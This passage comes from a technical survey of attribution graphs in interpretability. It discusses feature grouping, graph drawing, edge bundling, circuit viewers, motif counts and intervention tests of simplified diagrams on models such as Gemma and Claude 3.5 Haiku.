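In one example, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma completed with "Fork". The graph had several groups related to rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the team let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They take this as a sign that the model was planning ahead. The river groups could also reflect a simpler association, since "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river. Suppressing the river features would show whether they help to produce "Fork", but distinguishing planning from association would take more work.

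The other prompt was about an Academy Award for the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes*. The graph had separate groups for animation, documentaries and other award categories, which suggests that the model represented several possible answers at once.

Finding two interesting graphs in ten reviews is a useful result for so little human time. But nobody checked a sample of the other 990, so the number of interesting graphs the ratings missed is unknown. The rating model looked for unexpected mechanisms using group names and a few feature descriptions. The annotator had already been told to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted answer, so an unexpected mechanism might have looked irrelevant and been dropped before the rating began.

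### Groupings that depend on the claim

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping methods, including clustering features by the numbers they write into the model and by their connections in the graph, but the methods fell short. Newer pipelines use richer information, but their tests don't show whether they work better than those methods. ADAG's comparison didn't include either of the 2025 clustering methods, and it used hand-made groups only to test its descriptions. Patel and colleagues compared how easy their groups and human-made groups were to interpret, but didn't measure how often the two put the same features together. It would also help to know how often two experts agree, since a pipeline can't be expected to match one person's groups more closely than another person would.

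A more basic difficulty is that the right grouping depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. ADAG's similarities and Birardi's rules don't take that claim into account. Patel and colleagues' annotator is given the prompt and the likely answers, and could easily be given the researcher's hypothesis too. The groups would then probably fit the claim better, but there would be the same risk of circular reasoning as with grouping by hand.

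## Placing nodes, drawing edges and exploring the graph interactively

After pruning a graph and grouping its features, someone still has to arrange the remaining boxes and arrows on a page or screen. Their placement can change what a reader concludes, even though the numbers in the graph stay the same. Graph drawing researchers have studied placement for decades, mostly with other kinds of networks, such as friendships and flight routes.

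### Faithful pictures and readable ones

*Towards Faithful Graph Visualizations* (Nguyen and Eades, 2017) distinguishes a drawing's readability from its faithfulness. A drawing is readable if people can take it in easily, for example because few lines cross, and faithful if it matches the data. A poster large enough to show all million or so edges of a twenty-token attribution graph would be faithful but unreadable. On an ordinary screen, which has about two million pixels, the same drawing wouldn't even be faithful, because the lines would cover each other.

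Nguyen and Eades describe three kinds of faithfulness, which a graph of three features can illustrate. Suppose features a, b and c are stacked vertically with a at the bottom, and a single line without arrowheads runs from a through b to c.

Information faithfulness means that different graphs always produce different pictures. This picture doesn't meet that standard, because five graphs could produce it. An edge from a to c, hidden behind b, could exist alone or with one or both of the shorter edges, or only the two shorter edges could exist. Nguyen and Eades suggest a score of 1 divided by the number of graphs that share the picture, which is 0.2 here.

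Task faithfulness means that readers can answer a particular question correctly from the picture. In all five graphs, a can affect c, directly or indirectly, so the picture is faithful for the question of whether a can affect c at all, but not for whether it does so directly, which is what an edge in an attribution graph records.

Change faithfulness means that a change in the picture matches the change in the data. If all three edges exist and pruning removes the one from a to c, the picture stays exactly the same even though the data changed. The opposite failure is also common, because some layout programs rearrange everything when one edge appears or disappears. A person who moves a pruning threshold slightly then can't see what changed.

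To measure change faithfulness, Nguyen and Eades use Edward Tufte's "lie factor", the size of the change in the picture divided by the size of the change in the data, which is ideally 1. Their score is e raised to the power of minus the lie factor, which is flawed because it is highest when the lie factor is 0. The unchanged picture of a, b and c therefore gets a perfect score of 1, while an ideal picture gets only 0.37. It would make more sense to score how far the lie factor is from 1.

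Moving b slightly to one side reveals three separate lines and fixes the picture in all three respects.

### Layers that the model has already assigned

Most programs for drawing graphs with one overall direction use a method that Kozo Sugiyama and colleagues set out in 1981. It has three main steps:

1. Assign the nodes to layers so that every edge points from a lower layer to a higher one. An edge that skips layers gets an invisible placeholder in each layer it passes, which reserves space for it.
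2. Reorder the nodes within each layer to reduce the number of crossings.
3. Set the exact horizontal positions, keeping the order but making the edges as short and straight as possible.

Finding the order with the fewest crossings is too slow for large graphs, so programs use approximate methods. The barycentre method sorts the nodes in a layer by the average position of each node's neighbours in the adjacent layer. Suppose three words are at positions 1, 2 and 3. In the layer above, feature x has edges from words 2 and 3, y from word 1, and z from words 1 and 2. In the order x, y, z, the edges cross five times. The averages are 2.5, 1 and 1.5, so the method changes the order to y, z, x, which has no crossings.

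Attribution graph viewers leave far fewer layout choices. Anthropic's and Neuronpedia's viewers put token position on the horizontal axis and layer on the vertical one. An edge that leans to the right must have passed through attention, because only attention moves information between tokens. The model assembles its answer in the features above the last token. A chain like the seven Copenhagen features appears as a vertical stack, which makes the repetition easy to see.

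The fixed axes also make some crossings unavoidable. Suppose two edges run from layer 3 to layer 10, one from token 2 to token 8 and the other from token 4 to token 6. If the edges are straight lines, they have to cross, however the program orders the features within each token.

A program can still choose the order of features that share a token and a layer, their exact spacing, and the curve of each edge. These choices are enough to fix the picture of a, b and c, because b can move sideways within its token's space without appearing to belong to another token.

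Long prompts make the columns narrow. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced an "Expand" button on Neuronpedia for prompts of more than 16 tokens. The button spreads the tokens out and lets the user scroll sideways. This makes nodes easier to select, but an edge between distant tokens may no longer fit on the screen.

The simplified diagrams in papers usually don't use the grid. Ameisen and colleagues note that the position of a box in their intervention diagrams doesn't correspond to a token position unless they say so. A supernode can contain features from several tokens and layers, so it often has no single correct place. Someone who has just used the interactive viewer could easily assume that a box on the left represents an earlier word.

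Edges that skip layers also make graphs harder to read. In *Developing and Evaluating Quilts for the Depiction of Large Layered Graphs*, Bae and Watson (2025) report a 2011 experiment in which the layers were also fixed in advance. They asked 24 students to find a path between two marked nodes in random graphs of 50 to 200 nodes. The students took 55 seconds on average when no edges skipped a layer and 62 seconds when some did.

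In that experiment, there was at most one skipping edge for every four ordinary ones. Attribution graphs probably have a far higher proportion. Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers make 325 pairs, only 25 of which are adjacent. If edges were spread evenly over the pairs, there would be 12 skipping edges for every ordinary one.

### Edges that share a line

Edge bundling reduces clutter by drawing similar edges close together, like wires in a cable. A common version divides each edge into short segments, then pulls together edges with similar lengths, directions and positions.

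Suppose that, on the acronym prompt, "Digital" affects only a feature for D, "Analytics" only one for A, and "Group" only one for G. If a program bundles these three edges, the reader sees three words entering the bundle and three letters leaving it, but can't tell which word leads to which letter. There appear to be nine possible connections, six of which don't exist. In general, *k* separate edges through one bundle can look like as many as *k*² connections.

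*Fast and Faithful Edge Bundling using Spectral Sparsification* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measures this with an ambiguity score, the share of a node's apparent neighbours that are false. The score is two thirds for the three words and letters, and 0.9 for ten separate edges in one bundle.

Nguyen and Eades count the graphs that could produce the same bundle. Nine possible edges give 2⁹, or 512, graphs, but this overcounts slightly by including graphs in which a word or letter has no edge. Excluding those leaves 265. They also show a real case in which two graphs that differed in almost 10% of their edges looked identical after bundling.

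Bundling works better when the edges are chosen more carefully. Jiang and colleagues treat the graph as an electrical network and prefer to bundle edges with similar effective resistance, which depends on how many other routes connect their ends. They report average improvements over other methods of 46% on one measure and 17% on another. The measures are ambiguity and distortion (how much longer the edges become), but which figure belongs to which differs between the paper's abstract and introduction. In an attribution graph, the program would also have to bundle positive and negative edges separately.

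They also offer a faster procedure, which cuts running time by 61% by deleting many of the edges before bundling the rest. For an attribution graph, this would be a second round of pruning, which the reader might not know about.

Confluent drawing merges lines only when every connection suggested by the merged line exists. The lines work like railway tracks, where two nodes are connected if a train could travel between them without a sharp turn. If all three "Digital" features had edges to all six features for saying a word that starts with D, 18 edges could become nine tracks that meet at one junction. The three separate word–letter edges would not be merged.

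Nguyen and Eades still rate confluent drawings as unfaithful, because a reader may see a curve joining two nodes that share no edge. By their own definitions, this seems closer to a readability problem, since someone who knows the railway rule can recover every connection. The loss of weights is more serious for attribution graphs, because the thicknesses of nine tracks can't show 18 separate weights.

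Confluent drawing also leaves a lot of clutter, because real graphs have few groups in which everything connects to everything. As a compromise, *Edge-Path Bundling* (2021) proposes drawing a long edge along a path of other edges that connects the same two nodes, so that the method never joins unrelated edges.

This is a poor choice for attribution graphs. If a affects c both directly and through b, the method may draw the direct edge along the route through b, so the reader can't see that a also affects c directly. Researchers studying a circuit often want to know whether an effect is direct, while the difference between a direct flight and one with a stop may not matter much in an overview of a flight map.

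In *A Task Taxonomy for Edge and Trail Bundling*, Wallinger and Kobourov (2026) studied what people use bundling for. They collected 102 papers and found 444 mentions of tasks in 49 of them. The largest group of mentions was about finding the main bundles in a drawing. No paper mentioned comparing two individual edges or describing one in detail. Only eight papers discussed whether a particular bundle might be an artefact of the method.

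These counts cover what authors wrote about, so they don't measure how well people perform the tasks, and Wallinger and Kobourov note that experiments with users remain rare. But the pattern makes sense, since a bundle hides individual edges by design. Bundling could be useful for a first look at where most of the influence flows in an attribution graph. Anyone making a claim about one feature's effect on another should separate the lines first.

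### Diagrams, matrices and lists

An adjacency matrix avoids edge crossings. It has a row and a column for every node, and a coloured cell wherever an edge exists. In an attribution graph, the colour could show the sign of the edge and the shade could show its weight. The matrix for a graph of 55 nodes, the number left by the default threshold on one of Anthropic's acronym prompts, would have 3,025 cells. More than half would be empty because edges only run forward. Sorting the nodes by layer would put all the filled cells on one side of the diagonal.

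In *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022) compared matrices, node-link diagrams (dots joined by arrows) and a two-column layout that lists every node on both sides and draws the edges from left to right. They recruited 150 people online, 50 for each type of drawing, and showed them static images. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

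| Question | Nodes | Node-link | Matrix | Two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four kinds of network is this? | 500 | 46% | 8% | 14% |
| How many clusters are there? | 500 | 19% | 23% | 34% |
| Which of two networks has more links? | 500 | 12% | 10% | 24% |
| Does this node have more incoming or outgoing links? | 50 | 28% | 20% | 19% |

Matrices were the most reliable overall, though the differences between matrices and node-link diagrams on clusters and on the number of links could be due to chance. The last question is the closest to circuit analysis. An error rate of 28% on it is poor, given that the graph had only 50 nodes and guessing would give 50%.

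The densest networks in the experiment had 32 links per node. A pruned attribution graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, which is within the range Ameisen and colleagues describe, would have about 67 per node, so node-link diagrams would probably perform worse on such a graph than the experiment's results suggest.

None of the questions involved following a path, which is much of what people do with an attribution graph. Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017), in *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, gave many online participants a wider range of tasks and found significant differences between the two kinds of drawing. But they found no significant difference in accuracy when participants counted clusters, which agrees with the later result.

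Bae and Watson's experiment did test path finding. Besides node-link diagrams and matrices, it included quilts, which are chains of small matrices, one for each pair of neighbouring layers. An edge that skips a layer appears in a quilt as a coloured, numbered mark that shows the reader where to go next. The table shows the average time to find a path.

| Nodes | Node-link | Matrix | Quilt |
|---|---|---|---|
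| 50 | 40.0 s | 47.4 s | 33.8 s |
| 100 | 63.8 s | 81.8 s | 50.5 s |
| 200 | 71.1 s | 84.2 s | 55.4 s |

Students failed to find a path in 8% of the node-link diagrams, 5% of the matrices and 1% of the quilts. So matrices were slightly more reliable than node-link diagrams, although they were slower.

Bae and Watson note that node-link diagrams might have done better if the layout program had been free to move nodes between layers. Attribution graph viewers can't do this either, so the same restriction applies here. The success of quilts is less likely to carry over to attribution graphs. Bae and Watson thought that graphs with many more skipping edges would be unsuitable for this kind of layered drawing, and a quilt of an attribution graph would probably be full of coloured marks.

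Older experiments disagree about whether node-link diagrams keep their advantage over matrices as graphs grow. According to Bae and Watson, Mohammad Ghoniem and colleagues found that node-link diagrams were better only for finding paths, and that even this advantage was gone by 100 nodes. Bae and Watson found that node-link diagrams were still faster at 200 nodes. The two experiments used different kinds of graph and matrix, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

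*Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) surveyed what researchers mean by a "large" graph. About 80% of the studies in the survey used graphs with 100 nodes or fewer, according to Abdelaal and colleagues. Many pruned attribution graphs are several times larger.

Combining matrices with node-link diagrams could suit attribution graphs better than using either alone. *NodeTrix* (2007) draws the dense parts of a social network as small matrices and connects them with ordinary lines. A circuit diagram could keep its boxes and let readers click an arrow to open a matrix of the edges behind it. For the three "Digital" features and the six features for saying a word that starts with D, a three-by-six grid would show all 18 weights and make any negative ones easy to see, which a single merged arrow can't do.

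A plain list of edges is also completely faithful. Each row gives a source, a target and a weight, and sorting by weight shows a feature's strongest inputs faster than any drawing. Lists work badly for longer paths, because following the ten strongest inputs of each node for three steps produces 1,000 paths to consider. Neither Abdelaal and colleagues nor Bae and Watson tested lists.

### Hiding instead of deleting

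An interactive viewer can hide most of a graph without removing it. Ben Shneiderman's well-known advice from 1996 is to give an overview first, let the user zoom and filter, and provide details on demand. Readers can then still find arrows that aren't visible at first.

Degree-of-interest filtering, which George Furnas described in 1986, chooses what to show based on where the user is looking. Its basic form is

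interest = general importance − distance from the selected node

Suppose a viewer rates the importance of features from 1 to 10 and shows those with an interest of at least 5. Feature p has an importance of 9 but is five steps from the selected node, so its interest is 9 − 5 = 4 and the viewer hides it. Feature q has an importance of 6 but is one step away, so its interest is 6 − 1 = 5 and the viewer shows it. If the user then clicks on a node next to p, the viewer shows p and hides q.

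Influence pruning uses one ranking for the whole graph, so minor features lose their inputs even when a researcher wants to study them. Interest-based filtering would help with cases like the planning features for "accountant", which had little of the total influence but mattered for the choice of "an". The viewer could show such a feature's inputs when a researcher selects it, perhaps choosing them with the disparity filter, which compares each edge with the node's other inputs.

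Users can also open a supernode, normally drawn as one box, to see its features and the edges between them, and then close it again. Opening it would expose many of the problems that merging creates, such as members with opposite effects or a path that enters through one feature and leaves through another, unconnected one. The rest of the drawing should stay in place when a box opens, or the user will lose track of what changed. Showing the contents in a side panel may be the easiest way to do this.

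Another option is to replace recurring patterns with symbols. In 2013, Cody Dunne and Ben Shneiderman proposed symbols for patterns such as a fan, where one node connects to many others that have no other links, and a connector, where several nodes all link the same few neighbours. In an attribution graph, pruning by influence might remove every feature in a group of weak features between one token and the output. A connector symbol labelled "40 features, total weight 4" could stand for the group instead, showing its combined effect in the space of a single node.

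Hiding parts of a graph also has limits. A viewer can show only what its file contains, so it can't restore features that someone removed before saving the graph. Readers of a printed figure can't reveal anything hidden. Even with an interactive figure, many people probably never change the default view, so they never see the hidden edges.

### What the circuit viewers offer

Anthropic's viewer lets a researcher trace a path from node to node, return to earlier nodes, and look up a feature's details. The researcher builds a smaller graph by selecting nodes from the pruned one, then groups those nodes into supernodes. In the online versions of the simplified diagrams, pointing at a box shows information about each of its features.

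Neuronpedia offers the same kind of selection and grouping. Since August 2025, users have also been able to steer a feature or a supernode from within the graph and see how the model's output changes. They can also add and steer a feature that wasn't in the graph. This makes it quicker to test an arrow after drawing it, although Lin cautions that a successful steering result doesn't prove the hypothesis behind a circuit.

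*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, with a viewer designed to be simpler and easier to extend than Neuronpedia's. The viewer shows the text on which a feature is most active and an automatically written explanation. Users can define groups, connect them with edges and run interventions on whole groups. Because users add these edges, an arrow may represent a hypothesis rather than a measured effect. The paper doesn't say whether the arrows carry computed weights. A viewer of this kind should distinguish hypothesized edges from measured ones.

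Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its circuits consist of attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons instead of transcoder features. Node size shows the node's score, and edge opacity shows the edge's score. Users can zoom, control which pruned nodes appear, and change the edge threshold with a slider.

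A slider like this lets users quickly see which arrows depend on the exact threshold, which Parekh's stability scores measure through repeated pruning. CircuitKIT can also show two circuits from different methods or random seeds side by side, with heatmaps of how much they agree. Few published circuit diagrams include this information.

The library includes an editor for adding and removing nodes and edges by hand. This is convenient for preparing a figure, but the figure should then show which changes a person made. Large graphs are still hard to read in print, so the researchers chose a small five-layer model for the example graph in the CircuitKIT paper.

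### Counting patterns across many graphs

Network motif analysis, which Ron Milo and colleagues introduced in 2002, summarises a graph without drawing it. It counts small patterns of connected nodes and compares the counts with those in randomly rewired graphs. If a pattern occurs 120 times in the real graph and an average of 80 times in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 10 across the random graphs, its z-score is (120 − 80)/10 = 4.

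The most relevant pattern here is the feedforward loop, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had already noticed these loops in their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In an informal count, the loops were more common in each of 99 Neuronpedia graphs than in the random graphs, with an average z-score of 25.7.

This number is probably weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because the random graphs used for comparison probably contained backward edges. The same analysis found fewer cycles and two-way links in the attribution graphs than in the random ones. Attribution graphs can't contain either, because their edges only run forward. If the random graphs had the same restriction, as they supposedly did, they would also have had none, and the attribution graphs couldn't have had fewer.

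Three nodes that are all connected by forward edges always form a feedforward loop, whereas a quarter of triangles with random edge directions are cycles. At least some of the excess of feedforward loops in the main result could therefore come from the direction of the edges alone.

Pruning also affects the counts. When the edge threshold changed on a single graph, the similarity between the motif profiles ranged from 0.84 to 0.99, where 1 means the same profile. For three different models given the same prompt, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. Before attributing a difference in profiles to the models, a researcher would have to rule out a difference in pruning.

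Still, feedforward loops are clearly common in these graphs, so any drawing method that routes direct edges along indirect paths, as *Edge-Path Bundling* does, will hide many direct effects.

### Evidence borrowed from other graphs

None of the experiments with readers described here used attribution graphs. Fixed token and layer axes, supernodes and threshold sliders are regularly used with circuits, but the descriptions of the four viewers include no tests of whether people read the graphs correctly. Draye and colleagues, for example, evaluated their library on correctness and speed. Patel and colleagues tested labels for groups of features, but their judges were language models that were given no drawings. Bundling, confluent drawing, matrices, interest-based filtering and pattern symbols are borrowed from other kinds of graph.

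The borrowed results may not transfer well to attribution graphs. In the experiments by Abdelaal and colleagues and by Bae and Watson, edges were unweighted and any valid path counted as a correct answer. An attribution graph has positive and negative edge weights of very different sizes, and the researcher usually wants the strongest path. The participants were students with about half an hour of practice or online workers who had read a brief tutorial, while people who study circuits may spend hours on one graph.

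Researchers could test how layout affects readers by showing them the same pruned graph in several layouts and asking which of two features has the larger direct effect on a third, or whether one feature acts on the output only through another. The edge weights determine the right answers, so the test wouldn't require experiments on the model. It would measure mistakes that come from the drawing separately from mistakes already in the graph.

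## Testing a simplified diagram against the model

A diagram that matches its graph exactly can still misrepresent the model, so researchers change something inside the original model and check whether the effects match the arrows. Ameisen and colleagues tested their published diagrams this way, suppressing one supernode at a time and measuring the effect on the other supernodes and on the model's answer.

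### Suppressing a feature that writes to many layers

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, and the earlier ones affect the later ones. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. If an experimenter subtracts its contribution at layer 2 and lets the model run, the output of layer 3 may change too. Subtracting the feature's contribution at layer 3 as well would then count part of the effect twice, and over many layers the error could become large.

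Constrained patching avoids this double counting:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Choose the features to change, a factor by which to multiply their activity, and a range of layers.
3. At each layer in the range, adjust the recorded MLP output to reflect the features' new activity.
4. Run the model again with those adjusted outputs and the original attention patterns held fixed, but let the MLP layers after the range respond freely.
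5. Compare the later features and the logits with their original values.

A factor of 0 removes the features' contribution. Ameisen and colleagues usually used −1, which reverses it, so a feature that had added 3 now subtracts 3.

The layer where the range ends also affects the result, because a short range leaves out what the feature writes to later layers and a long one freezes the layers where its effects would have appeared. On the acronym prompt, the "Analytics" features affect the answer mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Extending the range should therefore strengthen the effect of suppressing them up to about layer 13, then weaken it.

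Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond to the change. It captures more of the effect, but each recomputation passes through the imperfect transcoder, and the errors can cascade.

### Acronyms and sums

The diagram for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" has one path for each letter of "DAG". When the team suppressed the features for a word, the features for its initial became less active, as the arrows suggest. The supernode for saying "DA" became less active when they suppressed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics".

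Suppressing the supernode for an A in second place hardly changed the score for "DAG" at a factor of −1 but lowered it at −5. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this supernode contains only one feature and acts on the answer indirectly. That explanation is reasonable, but a factor of −5 changes the feature's contribution by six times its original size. Suppressing an unrelated feature equally strongly would show whether any disturbance of that size lowers the score.

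The tests on addition are more convincing. For "calc: 36+59=", the diagram of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and two for its approximate size, one rougher than the other. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 reduced activity along the whole last-digit path, including the features for 6 plus 9 and for a sum ending in 5. The size paths were mostly unaffected. Haiku then gave 98 with high confidence instead of 95. The first digit was still correct, but the last digit was that of 9 plus 9.

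By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12. Haiku answered 91, and the team warn against reading much into the exact digits. Both results still fit the main point of the diagram, that the model works out the last digit separately from the rough size. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number had the opposite effect and left the last-digit path intact.

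This is good evidence because the diagram also correctly showed what would stay the same. A similar test supported the diagram for Michael Jordan's sport. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the score for "basketball" but a smaller one on the other supernode, as you would expect from two parallel paths.

### Arrows that can hardly fail

Many successful tests are weaker evidence for a diagram than they seem. Constrained patching changes one feature's output but keeps the attention patterns that the graph was built with, so a feature that reads that output directly is almost certain to respond as the diagram shows. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the response is guaranteed if the patching range ends at the reading feature's layer.

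A fall in the D features after suppressing "Digital" is therefore weak evidence for the acronym diagram. The later falls in the features for "DA" and in the score for "DAG" are better evidence, because those effects have to pass through MLP layers of the original model, which could have responded differently from the transcoder.

The team also chose the range of layers separately for each acronym supernode, using whichever lowered the answer's score most. The largest of many results will be large partly by chance. The team could have avoided this by fixing the range in advance, or controlled for it by running the same search on supernodes that the diagram shows as unimportant.

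The negative factors are harder to judge. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use them because setting features to zero didn't meaningfully change the model's prediction. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the role the graph shows. The rest could be in error nodes, in features left out of the box, or in layers outside the patching range. But if a diagram shows one box as the only source of an effect, removing that box should be enough to stop it. Transcoder features also never have negative activity normally, so reversing one puts the model in a state it might never reach in normal use.

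These tests mostly check the direction of an effect for a whole supernode at a time, but the graph makes much more detailed predictions about how strongly each feature affects every other one.

### Testing every feature

Ameisen and colleagues tested some of those detailed predictions on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in each graph, one at a time, and recorded how much the later features changed as a fraction of their original activity. They always patched three layers, starting with the one where the removed feature reads its input, so they couldn't choose the range that gave the best results. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence scores was 0.72, as mentioned earlier. Relatively few pairs of features had a high influence score but no effect, or a low score but a large effect.

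This is stronger evidence than the case studies because nobody chose the features to fit a story. Some of the agreement probably still comes from direct edges that were almost certain to agree. The comparison also ignores signs, so a graph with the sign of every edge reversed would score the same.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applied the same idea to image generators. For each graph, the researchers removed the 30 features with the most influence on other features from the original model, one at a time. After each removal, they measured the change in the input to each of the other 29, which gave 870 ordered pairs per graph. They used the original model because the replacement model would match the graph by definition.

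| Image model | Type of feature traced | Graphs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | Image | 51 | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Text | 35 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1 dev | Image | 80 | 0.62 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Image | 80 | 0.58 |

Individual graphs of FLUX.1 schnell ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, so a good average doesn't mean that any particular graph is reliable. The strongest effects were the easiest to predict, but among pairs with similar, weaker influence scores, the real effects could differ by a factor of ten or more. The team used graphs from its own case studies and may have favoured clear examples, although it didn't select the pairs within each graph.

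The researchers ran this test before pruning the graphs or merging positions. The test supports using influence to decide what to keep, but it didn't cover the smaller graph that a reader sees.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects on the two models' internal states. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with effects that were about the same size but pointed roughly 37 degrees apart. The mismatch grew considerably over the following layers.

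Larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these changes and much worse at predicting their size, even though they reproduce the MLP outputs more accurately. The team suspect that the predicted sizes are off because the local replacement model holds the normalisation denominators fixed, while the original model recalculates them. Whatever the cause, an arrow that spans a few layers is more trustworthy than a claim about a chain through most of the model.

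### The share that nobody measured

None of these tests measures how much of the model's answer a published diagram explains. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure this because their diagrams omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

Although this is a good reason to expect a low score, it is a weaker reason not to report one. If a diagram accounts for 40% of the influence, the other 60% might come from routine features, or it might include an unnoticed second way of reaching the answer. The authors can judge this better than their readers can. They could report separate shares of the influence for the boxes, the features they examined and left out, the features they never examined, and the error nodes.

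*DifFRACT* does something similar for the direct inputs to the feature it traces. In its pruned graphs, other features supply 84% of the input to text features but only 46% of the input to image features. Error nodes supply another 30% of the input to image features. From these figures, a reader can see that a graph of an image feature explains only about half of that feature's input.

Researchers could also measure sufficiency without penalising a diagram for omitting features that are active on maths problems in general. They could replace the activations outside the diagram with those from a similar prompt, such as "calc: 41+22=", instead of setting them to zero. The general maths features should be about equally active on both prompts, so this would barely change them. If the model then failed to answer 95, the diagram would be missing something specific to 36 and 59.

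*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a small example of how the choice of replacement values can change a test's result. In a toy transformer with a known circuit, one edge carries only information about each token's position. The circuit needs that edge if the test sets everything outside the circuit to zero, but not if the test substitutes values from another prompt, because the positions are the same in both prompts. Any sufficiency score should therefore come with a description of what replaced the missing parts.

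Ameisen and colleagues also suggest comparing a family of prompts and ignoring the features present in all of them. This would remove the maths-problem features, but it could also remove a mechanism that every prompt in the family uses.

### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo tested whether supernode labels are accurate enough to be used to control the model's answer. They ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B, using prompts about US state capitals, book authors, company founders, and painters' first names. As in the Dallas experiment, each intervention suppressed the features for one subject and amplified those for another. For example, suppressing 11 features for Holden Caulfield and amplifying 63 for Katniss Everdeen made the model output Suzanne Collins's first name with a probability of about 95%. The model then mentioned *The Hunger Games*.

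They left attention free to change, so the effects could fade or reverse in ways that frozen attention would prevent. Each swap had two controls. One used random features, matched in number and layer, from outside the relevant supernodes. The other used the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, and included enough of them to match the combined influence of the labelled features. The table shows how often the new answer appeared.

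| Subject | Pairs | Labelled supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly carry information in the first three domains. The result for paintings is uncertain because the influence control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs, and its difference from the labelled supernodes on those pairs could be due to chance.

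The success rates for labelled supernodes are also the best of many attempts. Each prompt has three concepts, such as city, state and capital, and Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of them. When a swap failed, they searched for a better strength. With all three concepts at the default strength, the rates were 31.4% for capitals, 6.7% for books, 23.5% for products and 4.4% for paintings. They ran a similar search over strengths for the random features, but tried only three sets per pair.

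The two success rates for random sets on state capitals are inconsistent as described. Single sets succeeded 4.6% of the time at the default strength, but the best of three reportedly succeeded only 0.7% of the time. The best of three can't do worse than the average, so the two figures probably come from different runs or scoring rules. Even if no two sets succeeded on the same pair, a 4.6% rate per set would give at most about 14% for the best of three, still far below 72.8%.

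On the book prompts, changing the features for the book and the author succeeded 66.7% of the time, but changing the character features as well reduced this to 5.6%. Someone reading a diagram with arrows from character to book to author would have no reason to expect this drop. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the character features represent what the model reads, while the book and author features represent what it should produce. This fits the results but doesn't explain why changing all three lowers the success rate so much.

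### When random features work just as well

In the same experiment, intervening on random features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases. In every domain except state capitals, this was more often than with the labelled supernodes. The random interventions also amplified features twentyfold, which presumably caused much of the damage, so the figures don't apply directly to the gentler tests on acronyms and sums. A lower score for the right answer is weak evidence for a diagram unless an equally strong disturbance elsewhere has less effect. A disturbance is much less likely to produce a particular new answer by accident, or to change the last digit of a sum without changing the first.

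*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for applying this kind of control to the whole method. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made a great many comparisons without correcting for chance. The equivalent for interpretability is to run the full analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism, usually one with the same architecture and random weights, and check whether the analysis still finds an explanation.

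Interpretability methods often seem to find structure in random networks. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers, and studies in which circuit methods produced explanations of small random networks. In its own example, a randomly initialised language model appears to contain information about whether film reviews are positive.

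To turn this into a statistical test, researchers can score the explanation of the trained network and compare it with the scores for, say, 20 random networks. If the trained network scores higher than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The score has to measure something the graph could fail at, such as predicting the effects of interventions, rather than how sensible the labels sound.

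This control takes a lot of compute for attribution graphs, because each random network would presumably need its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Training transcoders for twenty random versions would take about 4,200 hours. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists controls that need less compute, such as randomising one block of the network, rotating its internal state at one layer, or shuffling labels. A partly trained copy of the model is another option, if one exists.

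The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses. The exemption covers many attribution graphs, but not a published diagram presented as showing how a model reached its answer.

A successful intervention doesn't show that the researchers needed the graph to choose it. *DifFRACT* tested this on prompts for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which FLUX.1 schnell often draws in red. Suppressing a feature for red, along with three features chosen from its graph, produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, up from 36.2% with no intervention. Choosing the three extra features because they tended to be active together with the red one gave 76.7%, and the difference could be due to chance. Suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for those chosen by co-activity.

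### Catching a wrong prune, a wrong group or a missing path

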